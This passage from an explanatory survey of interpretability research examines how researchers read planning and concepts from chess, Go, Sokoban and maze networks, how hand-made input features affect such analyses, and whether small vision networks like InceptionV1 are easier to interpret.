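The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every activation in the residual stream belongs to a particular square. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves at the squares those moves involve. With 15 layers, this left only 15 × 64 = 960 combinations of layer and square to test. Attention also helped, because each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights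 for how much information each square takes from every other. In a convolutional network, the same information would have to spread a few squares at a time.

Most chess positions would have been poor test cases, because a strong player can often find the right move without calculating. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a second network, Little Demon 2, to select suitable positions. It is a convolutional chess network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times smaller than the network they were studying. They did not try to explain how Little Demon 2 works.

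They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave a probability of at most 10% to every move the player needed to find, and the large network gave each of those moves at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious and the rest of the sequence was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

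The researchers also used the small network to choose the second board for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding or removing one pawn, or by moving one other piece. They kept the boards on which the large network's probability for the original best move fell below 10% but the small network's assessment of that move barely worsened. From these, they picked the board that changed the small network's output least. Such a change matters for a reason that the small network does not detect, so patching between the two boards isolates the computations that only the large network performs.

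This made a large practical difference. In earlier attempts with ordinary tactical puzzles, the effects were noisy and often small, and patching from a randomly chosen position made many parts of the network look important. The method also limits what the results apply to. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece there. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

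In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then delivers checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count a move by either player as one move, so the rook's move is the third. When they patched one square at a time in layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

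They then traced part of the route the information takes. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

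Another 78 of the network's 360 heads attend between squares that a knight, bishop or rook can move between. For puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers blocked the heads for the third move's piece type from reading the square where that piece lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other piece types had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads partly to work out what the piece would do after landing there.

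Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model for reading information from a network's activations. Given the first move, the probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so it could not have been working out the answer by itself. Patching is stronger evidence, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

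The experiments are convincing evidence that future moves influence the network's choice in these positions, but they don't show how the network calculates those moves. The lead researcher later said that it had been surprisingly easy to find evidence of look-ahead without understanding much about the network's algorithms. For example, L12H12's attention weights show which squares exchange information, but not what that information is or how earlier layers produced it. The network also has an extra component that adjusts its attention weights, which would make it harder to explain why particular squares exchange information.

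*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves, but even for the seventh, where its accuracy was low, it did better than on a random network. Head L12H12 also contributed to these longer sequences, especially those ending in checkmate, while head L12H17 seemed to matter more in the others.

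The 2025 results also show that the mechanism depends on the position. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the first two moves shared a square and the third landed elsewhere. In three-move puzzles where all three squares were different, patching any single head had little effect. An explanation built around L12H12 would therefore cover only one family of positions.

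The original experiments followed only one line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two first moves of roughly equal strength. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is evidence that the network takes both continuations into account. It could still have learned to recognise common tactical patterns several moves long, without working through the moves one by one. Cruz leaves open whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

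### A Sokoban network that researchers can read from its weights

Researchers have explained much more of a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The training levels have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares are always walls.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters, a size they consider an ideal balance between complexity and tractability. The network has three layers with 32 channels each and runs through all of them three times before every move, which gives it nine steps of computation with only three layers' worth of weights. About 0.8 million of its parameters are in a final MLP that does no planning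 and only turns the last layer's activations into a move. The part that makes the plan has about half a million.

The network learned from rewards for solving levels, without a model of the game or a procedure for planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found plans in its activations. They trained probes for concepts relevant to planning, watched the plans form, and changed the activations to check that the plans affected the agent's behaviour. The network's planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at the same time.

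Taufeeque and colleagues obtained similar results in 2024 on harder levels. For each square, their best probe predicted the direction in which the network would later push a box from there, with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to change the probe's prediction changed the move accordingly in 49% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted an edit that worked for any of the three other directions, leaving out moves that would obviously trap the box. A probe for the player's own path predicted fairly well, but editing the activations through it had much less effect, with success rates of 7% on the first measure and 21% on the second.

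They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before making a push. The plan that the probe reads changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times, so the agent appears to use harmless moves to get more computation. They tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because they could find no representation of how good each plan was.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights and all 96 of its channels, and could read the plan directly from individual channels, without a probe. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box-right" channel means that the network plans to push a box to the right from that square. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which hold the planned routes of boxes or the player. Another 16 hold the next move or the positions of objects. They found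 no clear meaning for the remaining 21.

One test of the labels erased what a set of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those activations from the current image. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing random sets of 37 path channels, to match the size of the other group, reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels clearly matter more for remembering a plan, but the others matter somewhat too.

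Each path channel has a meaning, so the weights between the channels also have meanings. For example, suppose a corridor has five squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. In an idealised version of the mechanism, the first layers activate the box-right channel at square 1 and at square 4, from which a push to the right would move the box onto the target. One set of weights extends the activation forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backwards from square 4 to square 3. The two segments then meet, and the channel holds a complete route.

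Weaker weights pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. Walls contribute negative values, and the same weights that extend a route also spread these values back along it. This erases dead ends and lets an alternative develop. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at certain wall squares to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Where two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains. Setting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active at once.

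The researchers also used the explanation to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level. This supports the explanation more strongly than a description that merely matches the network, because it shows that the researchers knew which weights to change and in which direction.

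The 2025 account undermines the earlier conclusion that the network does not search. The network develops competing routes, weakens those that fail and selects among the rest, and the activations in its path channels behave somewhat like estimates of a move's value. The 2024 team had looked for a separate value for each complete plan, which the network does not seem to have. A probe can only detect what the researcher thought to look for, whereas the weights show how the network uses its activations.

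Taufeeque and colleagues believe that this is the most detailed description of any network of comparable complexity. No other explanation of a game-playing network discussed here is nearly as thorough. It is still partial, as they acknowledge. The 21 unlabelled channels remain unexplained, and many of the weights only roughly follow the idealised patterns. It would also fall far short of ARC's standard, because it provides no way to calculate how many levels the network solves. The detailed work covers one trained network, although the main mechanisms also appeared in four others that started from different random weights.

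### A maze network with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The network was trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes heads for the top right anyway. The researchers chose the network because of this flaw and because it was large enough to be a challenge. They wanted to find the part of the network that represents the goal.

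About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map. By looking at the maps for different mazes, the researchers found 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly convey the position of the cheese, but they also convey something else.

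Setting a single activation in one of these 11 channels to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. They also did not work out how the 11 channels get the cheese's position, or how later layers turn it into a route.

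### Is size the reason?

| Network | Parameters | Architecture | Question | Depth of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | 1.29 million | Convolutional and recurrent, 3 layers run 3 times per move | How does it represent and construct a plan? | Labels for 75 of 96 channels, and an account of the main planning steps in terms of weights |
| Maze agent | 3.5 million | Convolutional, 15 layers | Where does it represent its goal? | 11 channels that partly control its destination |
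| Leela Zero (Go) | 47 million | Convolutional, 40 residual blocks | How does it detect a ladder breaker? | One channel with 79.9% of the effect, and a partial list of the parts behind it |
| Leela Chess Zero | 109 million | Transformer, 15 layers | Does it look ahead? | Good evidence that it does, but no algorithm |

The smallest network has been explained in the most depth, but size is not the only reason. The Sokoban network uses the same three layers repeatedly, so an explanation of their weights applies each time they run. Leela Zero has different weights in each of its 40 blocks, and a channel's role can change partway through the network. Even if the two had the same number of parameters, the Sokoban network would probably be easier to interpret.

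The tasks also differ. A Sokoban plan is a route on a grid, so a channel that holds a route looks like a drawing of it. No equally simple picture shows why a chess position is winning. The explanation of the chess network is also shallow partly because Jenner and colleagues set out to show that the network looks ahead, which requires less than showing how. Effort also matters. Several successive studies examined the Sokoban network, while the lead researcher on the first chess study had no previous experience in interpretability and spent three or four months on it.

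To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train one architecture at several sizes on the same game, then study the same question in each network with similar effort. None of these studies did that. The closest comparison is by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, who trained two other networks on Sokoban. A simpler recurrent network, with one layer that runs once per move, showed the same main behaviours as the larger one. A residual network without recurrence also had a plan that affected its moves, but the other findings did not hold for it.

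## What do hand-made input features do to an analysis?

The ladder researchers chose Leela Zero over KataGo, another Go program. In KataGo, a conventional program determines which stones a ladder can capture, and the network receives the result along with the board, so the network does not have to compute this itself.

### The inputs of two Go networks

Both networks receive the board as a stack of planes, which are grids of ones and zeros that each mark one kind of information. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists KataGo's 18 planes. Leela Zero also has 18, but they contain different information.

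| Information | Leela Zero | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Stones of each player | 16 (last eight time steps) | 2 (current board) |
| Side to move | 2 | 0 |
| Locations of the last five moves | 0 | 5 |
| Points that are on the board | 0 | 1 |
| Moves that the rules forbid because they repeat a position | 0 | 1 |
| Stones with one, two or three liberties | 0 | 3 |
| Stones that a ladder can capture, now and one and two turns ago | 0 | 3 |
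| Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder | 0 | 1 |
| Pass-alive areas of each player | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

The last four kinds of information, which fill nine planes, come from code written specifically for Go. An area is pass-alive if an algorithm can prove it safe even when the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. The plane for forbidden moves also needs some code, but it encodes a rule of the game, not a tactical judgement. KataGo also receives ten numbers about the whole position, such as the komi (the points White gets for moving second) and which players recently passed.

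Leela Zero's inputs are much closer to raw data, but people designed them too. Leela Zero copies AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program with 17 input planes, one of which was all ones if Black was to move and all zeros if White was. A convolutional layer treats everything beyond the edge of the board as zero, so this plane showed where the board ended only when Black was to move. This slightly favoured Black, so Leela Zero's developers added an eighteenth plane to correct it.

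KataGo's inputs have changed since Wu's paper. In *vibego-b7c106nbt*, sanderland trained a small network to imitate a public KataGo network. The small network takes 14 of the spatial channels in version 7 of KataGo's inputs, plus two global values. The name "KataGo" therefore doesn't specify which features a particular network receives, and a researcher can only be sure by reading that network's input code.

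### Why a ladder plane spoils the ladder question

In the ladder study's pairs of boards, Leela Zero's only clue was the breaker, a single distant stone. In KataGo, adding the breaker would also change the ladder input planes where the ladder starts. Patching would probably trace much of the effect to those planes, and the algorithm that computes them is ordinary code that anyone can already read. For this reason, the Leela Zero researchers thought KataGo's plane for moves that catch the opponent in a ladder made the behaviour uninteresting to study in that network.

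KataGo's input planes show whether a ladder works now, but not which empty points would break it if the defender played there. Strong players look for these points because a move that breaks a ladder and also does something useful nearby gains a turn. KataGo has to learn to find them from experience, and a researcher could still study how it does this.

KataGo also uses global pooling, which would have weakened the study's argument about how early in the network information about a distant breaker can reach the ladder. Two or three of KataGo's blocks take the average and maximum of a channel over the whole board and add a function of them to other channels at every point. After the first of these blocks, the breaker's distance from the ladder no longer sets a firm limit on when that information can arrive.

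A network won't necessarily learn to compute a feature that is left out of its input. Before KataGo, its developer trained smaller networks on human games. Networks trained to mark ladders learned to do so easily, and three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders about ten points long. Networks trained to predict the next move mostly failed to pick up long ladders, even with an added component that carried information along diagonals. The developer suspected that human experts seldom start a ladder that fails, so the games contain few examples of what happens when one does. With ladders as an input, the network mostly handled them well, though it still made mistakes.

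Leela Zero learned from its own games, where bad ladders are presumably more common, and it does distinguish working ladders from broken ones. Researchers who pick a network with raw inputs should test whether it has the skill they want to study before looking for the mechanism.

### The price of leaving features out

Hand-made features make training faster. Wu trained several versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out a different component every time. The full version reached a rating of 1329 Elo, and the version without game-specific features reached 1168. Under the usual Elo formula, a player 161 points ahead scores about 72%. Wu estimates that training without the features takes 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

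That probably overstates the value of the features, because the weaker version also lacked two small optimisations for the end of the game. One forbids moves in pass-alive territory after a certain number of consecutive passes. The other slightly favours passing when playing on would lead to the same score. Wu did not test these separately, or the ladder planes apart from the liberty planes, so the effect of leaving out only the ladder planes is unknown.

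In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) tested the effect of including liberties in the input to networks trained to predict professional players' moves. Their basic input had three planes, one for each player's stones and one for any point forbidden by the ko rule, which stops players from endlessly recapturing the same stone. A seven-plane version divided each player's stones into those with one, two, and three or more liberties. With all of their techniques, a five-layer network predicted 36.77% of moves correctly. Removing the liberty planes lowered accuracy to 35.65%. Removing the symmetry built into the weights, which ensures that a reflected board gives a reflected answer, lowered it further, to 34.95%.

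The loss from leaving out features is modest in both experiments. The extra training matters more to a researcher who wants to train a new network than to one studying a public network such as Leela Zero, which is already trained. KataGo's main run took 19 days on up to 28 GPUs. If the factor of 1.55 held for the whole run, a version without the features would take about 29 days.

### What a supplied feature offers an analyst

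A hand-made input feature gives the analyst a part of the network whose meaning is known in advance. KataGo's first layer is a convolution with 5 × 5 weights for each pair of input plane and output channel. In a version with 256 channels, 6,400 weights connect the plane for ladder captures to the rest of the network. A researcher can list the channels with the largest of these weights and trace them through later layers. Leela Zero has no such starting point, so the researchers had to find channel 118 by patching.

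This starting point suits questions about how the network uses a fact rather than how it discovers one. A working ladder isn't always worth playing, since the captured stones may be worth less than a move elsewhere, and the ladder planes don't include that judgement. A researcher who knows exactly where the tactical fact enters the network can study how the network weighs it against the rest of the board.

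Hand-made input features also let researchers intervene more directly. In KataGo, a researcher can change the input planes that mark ladders without changing the stones. Leela Zero has no ladder planes, so changing what it computes about a ladder requires either changing the stones, which affects everything else about the position, or editing an internal channel whose meaning is uncertain.

### Does the network use the feature?

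A network may rely on a supplied feature, ignore it, or recompute it from the raw board. Editing the input planes that encode the feature can help distinguish these cases. For KataGo's ladder planes, the test needs four runs, combining two boards (one with a ladder breaker and one without) with two settings of the planes. The invented numbers below are log probabilities of the move that continues the ladder.

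| | Planes mark a working ladder | Planes mark no ladder |
|---|---|---|
| No breaker on the board | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Breaker on the board | −1.5 | −3.5 |

Changing the planes lowers the logarithm by 2.0 on either board, and adding the breaker lowers it by 0.5 under either setting of the planes. The two ordinary positions (top left and bottom right) differ by 2.5, so the planes account for 80% of the difference. This network would rely mainly on the planes but also respond to the breaker itself.

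If the two rows were the same, the network would not be getting the ladder's outcome from the stones. If the two columns were the same but the rows differed, the network would not be using the planes and might be computing the ladder's outcome from the stones. A breaker also affects the area around it, as any stone does, so the researcher needs a control with the extra stone just outside the ladder's path. All four ladder planes should change together so that they don't contradict each other.

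In two of the test's four runs, the planes contradict the stones. This practically never happened in training, because the same program filled in the planes for every position. The network's response to a contradiction may therefore reveal little about its normal behaviour. Some versions of Leela Zero responded nonsensically to komi values missing from their training, and a false ladder plane could cause the same problem.

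KataGo's komi input is much safer to edit than its ladder planes, which the stones determine. Komi varied randomly in the training games, so similar boards occurred with different komi values. A researcher who edits the komi also has to update another global input, which depends on whether the komi and the board size are odd or even.

Another approach is to train a twin, a network with the same architecture and training but without the feature. The twin never receives contradictory inputs, so its behaviour is easier to interpret. If it evaluates ladders about as well as the original, the feature was not essential for learning them. But the twin can't show how the original uses its ladder planes, because it may learn to compute ladders itself even if the original does not. Two networks can also learn different mechanisms because their random initial weights differ, so a convincing comparison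 would need several of each. Wu's version without game-specific features is close to such a twin, but it omits all of those features at once, and the published comparison covers only playing strength.

Removing a feature can also change the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. KataGo's developer reported that blind spots for large groups short of liberties seemed to disappear when the network received liberty counts. With ladder inputs, the program stopped making mistakes in common ladders but became weaker in rare positions where the best plan is to chase a broken ladder across the board, because it searched that plan less.

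### Probing a network with an engineered input

Engineered inputs also make probe results harder to interpret. A probe that detects ladders in KataGo's middle layers may only be detecting the ladder plane from the input, which residual connections can carry forward almost unchanged. The researcher therefore has to run the same probe on the input to see how much the network adds.

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared linear probes trained on the input of the small network in the chess program Stockfish with probes trained on the output of its first hidden layer. The input is already a rich description of the position, in which each value represents a particular piece on a particular square, combined with the location of a king. Pálsson and Björnsson took their labels from Stockfish's older evaluation function, a hand-written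 formula that adds up scores for concepts such as material, king safety and control of space.

For every concept, the probes were more accurate after the first layer than on the input, but the size of the gain varied widely. The score for "winnable", which accounts for endgames that are hard to win despite an advantage, rose more than fourfold. The score for "space", which measures how much of the centre is secure, barely rose. This suggests that the network learns to extract "winnable", but that its first layer adds almost nothing to what a linear probe can already read about "space" from the input. Telling these two cases apart requires probing the input as well as the hidden layer.

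But a low score doesn't show that the network lacks a concept. Stockfish's network evaluates attacks on the king well, yet its evaluations agree poorly with the hand-written measure of king safety. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has learned a better way to evaluate king safety. Linear probes also have trouble separating the information in such a small network because it is so compressed.

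### Inputs that get in the way

Raw inputs can also make an analysis harder. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied originally received the past eight boards, so every altered board in their patching experiments would have needed a plausible history. They tried replacing the history with zeros, repeating the current board, and inventing a legal but meaningless sequence of moves. The network's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot, and they could not tell why.

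Jenner and colleagues solved this by fine-tuning the network until it behaved the same with or without a history. They then ran all their experiments without one, so their results are strictly about the modified network. It was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in games between the two. Some attention heads they had already interpreted also seemed to do the same job after fine-tuning, although they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

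Fine-tuning KataGo on positions in which the ladder planes are sometimes blank could make tests that blank those planes more reliable, because the network's training would then have included such inputs. But the fine-tuning might also teach the network to compute ladders from the stones, so the researcher would have to compare the fine-tuned network with the original on ordinary inputs.

Previous moves can also give a network a shortcut. Clark and Storkey left them out of the input because their network might have learned to play near the latest move instead of evaluating the position. They cite an earlier Go network whose accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% when its designers removed previous moves, a far larger drop than Clark and Storkey saw from removing liberties. An analyst who wants to know how a network judges a position should therefore be at least as careful about move-history inputs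 as about hand-made features.

The chess network also has an engineered feature. Each square comes with a list of 64 ones and zeros that marks every square some type of piece could reach from it in one move. The list for a corner square has 23 ones, 21 for queen moves (which include rook and bishop moves) and two for knight moves. The list for the central square d4 has 35. These lists don't depend on the position, so they contain no information about which pieces are on the board or which ones block the way.

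The network was given a fixed list of possible moves, which makes the 78 attention heads that follow piece moves a little less surprising. It didn't have to learn from scratch which squares those moves connect, although it did have to separate the types of piece. The evidence for look-ahead is largely unaffected, because the list contains no information about which move will be good two turns later.

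### Outputs that come with labels

KataGo also has outputs that help an analyst. Besides choosing a move and predicting the winner, it predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for the current player to −1 for the opponent. Wu calls this an auxiliary target, an additional thing for the network to predict during training. Averaged over the board, errors in ownership count as much in training as errors in the game's result. They give the network feedback about particular areas. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership errors are concentrated in that corner.

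Training without the ownership and score predictions reduced KataGo's rating from 1329 to 1139 Elo, a slightly larger drop than from removing the hand-made inputs and the optimisations for passing. KataGo predicts each point's ownership with convolutions that use only the values at that point, so an analyst knows that the ownership information must be there by the end of the main network. A researcher can also compare the ownership predictions before and after an intervention without training a separate probe.

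*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses the ownership map to measure territorial control.

 

To check that the measure was not an artefact of KataGo's extra output, the researchers also estimated ownership with Leela Zero, which has no such output. They had it play each position to the end 200 times and averaged the results. A check like this can show that the ownership map is a sound prediction, but not that KataGo uses it to choose moves. To test that, a researcher would have to alter the internal values behind the map and see whether the preferred move changes.

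An auxiliary target can make a finding harder to interpret, just as an input feature can. KataGo learns to predict the opponent's next move purely as an aid to training, so finding that move in its activations would be poor evidence that the network had learned to look ahead on its own. There is some evidence that a network can learn to represent ownership without being trained to predict it. One of the KataGo developer's earlier networks, trained only to predict human moves, had a channel that looked very much like a map of expected territory.

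### Keeping the hand-written code outside the network

A researcher can get many of the benefits of labels without giving the network hand-made input features, by running the hand-written code separately and comparing its output with the network's activations. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* does this for chess and Othello. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper uses hand-written code for about 1,000 board properties, such as whether there is a pinned piece, to automatically find the autoencoder features that match them.

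*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies similar rule-based tests to features from a strong chess network. The tests measure how often a property is present when a feature is active (precision) and how often the feature is active when the property is present (recall). For concepts too vague to define in code, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) took labels from the comments in 10,000 annotated Go games and trained linear probes to predict the labels from Go networks' activations.

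External labels leave the network's computation intact, but they don't give researchers a way to intervene on it, and the code that produces them may compute something different from what the network represents. KataGo's developer expects this problem with liberties. If a group has two liberties but the opponent needs a preparatory move before filling one of them, capturing the group takes three moves, which is the count that matters in a fight. A probe for the literal number of liberties could do badly on a network that represents the number of moves to capture instead.

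Research on KataGo itself has mostly examined its outputs, and neither of the two studies below traces a circuit. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) measured how combinations of stones affect KataGo's estimate of who will win. Relatively few combinations mattered, but most of those involved many stones, which makes them hard for people to interpret. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compared KataGo's moves with perfect play in endgame puzzles, using stronger and weaker networks and different amounts of search.

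Eyes may be a better subject for such a study than ladders or liberties. An eye is an empty space that a group surrounds, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture. KataGo's inputs do not count eyes, although the pass-alive planes mark some groups that are already provably safe. The count matters only up to two, which should make it easier to recognise in the activations. The study could also try to explain a known failure, in which KataGo misjudges large circular groups so badly that an opponent can capture them. KataGo's developer found the same misjudgement in four independently trained Go programs and suspects that the networks count a partial eye repeatedly as information travels around the circle.

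## Are smaller or older vision networks easier to read?

Researchers have compared image classifiers more systematically than game-playing networks. Much of the early work on circuits examined one classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, it won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs. InceptionV1 is small for an image classifier, with 6.8 million parameters, and has a reputation for being unusually easy to read. If its size or age is the reason, larger and newer networks should be harder to read in a fair comparison.

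### Why circuit research began with InceptionV1

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses InceptionV1 for its demonstrations because the network's neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", meaning that many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as a floppy ear. The researchers did not know why and were still investigating.

Distill, the online journal that published a later project on InceptionV1's circuits, gave the network's size as a reason. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, counting each channel as one, which Distill considered few enough for a group to study individually. At half an hour per neuron, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person working full time.

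InceptionV1's architecture also suits this kind of study because it predates residual connections, so each layer receives its input only from the layer before it. But some parts of a layer first compress the previous layer into a few channels and then apply a larger convolution. The circuits researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a single grid of weights between any two neurons, which is an approximation because it ignores a ReLU between the two steps.

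InceptionV1's reputation for being easy to read may also come partly from the tools used to study it. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase a chosen unit's activation, which produces a picture of what the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers had tuned the method's settings mainly on InceptionV1. The same settings worked less well on other networks, which could make those networks look less readable than they are.

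### Reading a curve detector from its weights

One of the first circuits researchers read in InceptionV1 detects curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in layer mixed3b that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. These neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

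The weights between an early curve detector and a neuron in mixed3b form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. If the two have similar orientations, the large positive weights form an arc, and the weights around it are slightly negative or close to zero, so the neuron activates strongly when short pieces of curve lie along the arc. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

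In an idealised version, the arc covers five positions, with weights of +1 for early detectors of the right orientation and −1 for those of the opposite one. A complete arc gives a sum of 5, and an arc missing two pieces gives 3. A curve that bends the other way gives −5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The pattern of a curve detector's weights rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation, so an explanation of one neuron largely applies to the others in its family. "Readable" here means that a person can say what a neuron's large weights do and use them to predict its response. Olah and colleagues checked their reading in several ways. Feature visualisation produced curves, and the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected orientation. Rotating those photographs lowered the neuron's activation and raised that of the next neuron in the family. Later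 neurons that respond to circles and spirals also used the curve detectors as expected.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built an artificial version of the curve-detecting neurons, setting the weights by hand according to their explanation. Its responses to drawn curves were close to those of the original neurons over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because someone who had misunderstood the main weights would be unlikely to build a working copy.

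*Curve Detectors* examines neuron 379 of the family, which is active in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with an opposing orientation. Images with strong activations reliably contained a curve, but they are rare, and he noticed no curve in many images with weaker activations.

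To allow for this, the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 100 on 1% of inputs counts as much as an activation of 1 on all of them. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they did find faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Still, the 55% figure supports the label "curve detector" much less strongly than the hand-built copy does. The neuron is also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift its activation by several standard deviations.

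*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve-detecting features in the layer beyond the family of neurons, at orientations that fall between those the neurons detect. A researcher who examined only single neurons would have missed them.

### Neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dogs' heads across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two pathways and respond to a head facing either way. After studying neurons for thousands of hours, the researchers believed that a typical neuron is understandable.

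Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Some of this mixing seems to be superposition. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in one layer that detects only cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

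InceptionV1 is one of the most closely studied small classifiers, but it is still only partly explained more than a decade after its release. Each of its main layers has parallel branches, and neurons with related functions tend to gather in the same branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples of this specialisation in five of the later layers, but describes it as still an enigma in those layers.

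### A test on nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether the units of larger and newer classifiers are easier for people to understand. They had reason to expect improvement, since a larger network may rely less on superposition. They chose nine networks, with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, to compare several design choices.

| Design choice | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From InceptionV1 (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
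| Width and depth | InceptionV1, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 |
| Type of computation | ViT-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, trained on 1 million ImageNet images, and Clip versions of both, trained on 400 million images |
| Resistance to adversarial changes | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

The experiment tested 84 units from each network, each picked by choosing a layer at random and then a random unit in it. For each unit, a participant saw nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. Two new photographs appeared between these sets, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and the participant had to choose the one with the higher activation. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

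The task had two versions, a natural one in which the 18 example images were photographs and a synthetic one in which they were feature visualisations. To make the synthetic comparison fairer, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings separately for each unit. They left the two ViT networks out of the synthetic version because there was no generally accepted way to make feature visualisations for them.

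Each participant, a crowd worker, completed at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five very easy ones to check attention. For every network and version, the researchers recruited until 63 people had passed the checks, which gave 30 answers per unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of the responses passed every check.

With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and neither more parameters nor more training data raised the score. People scored lower on ConvNeXt-B and the ViT networks than on InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine. The networks classified images with about 60% to 85% accuracy, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand.

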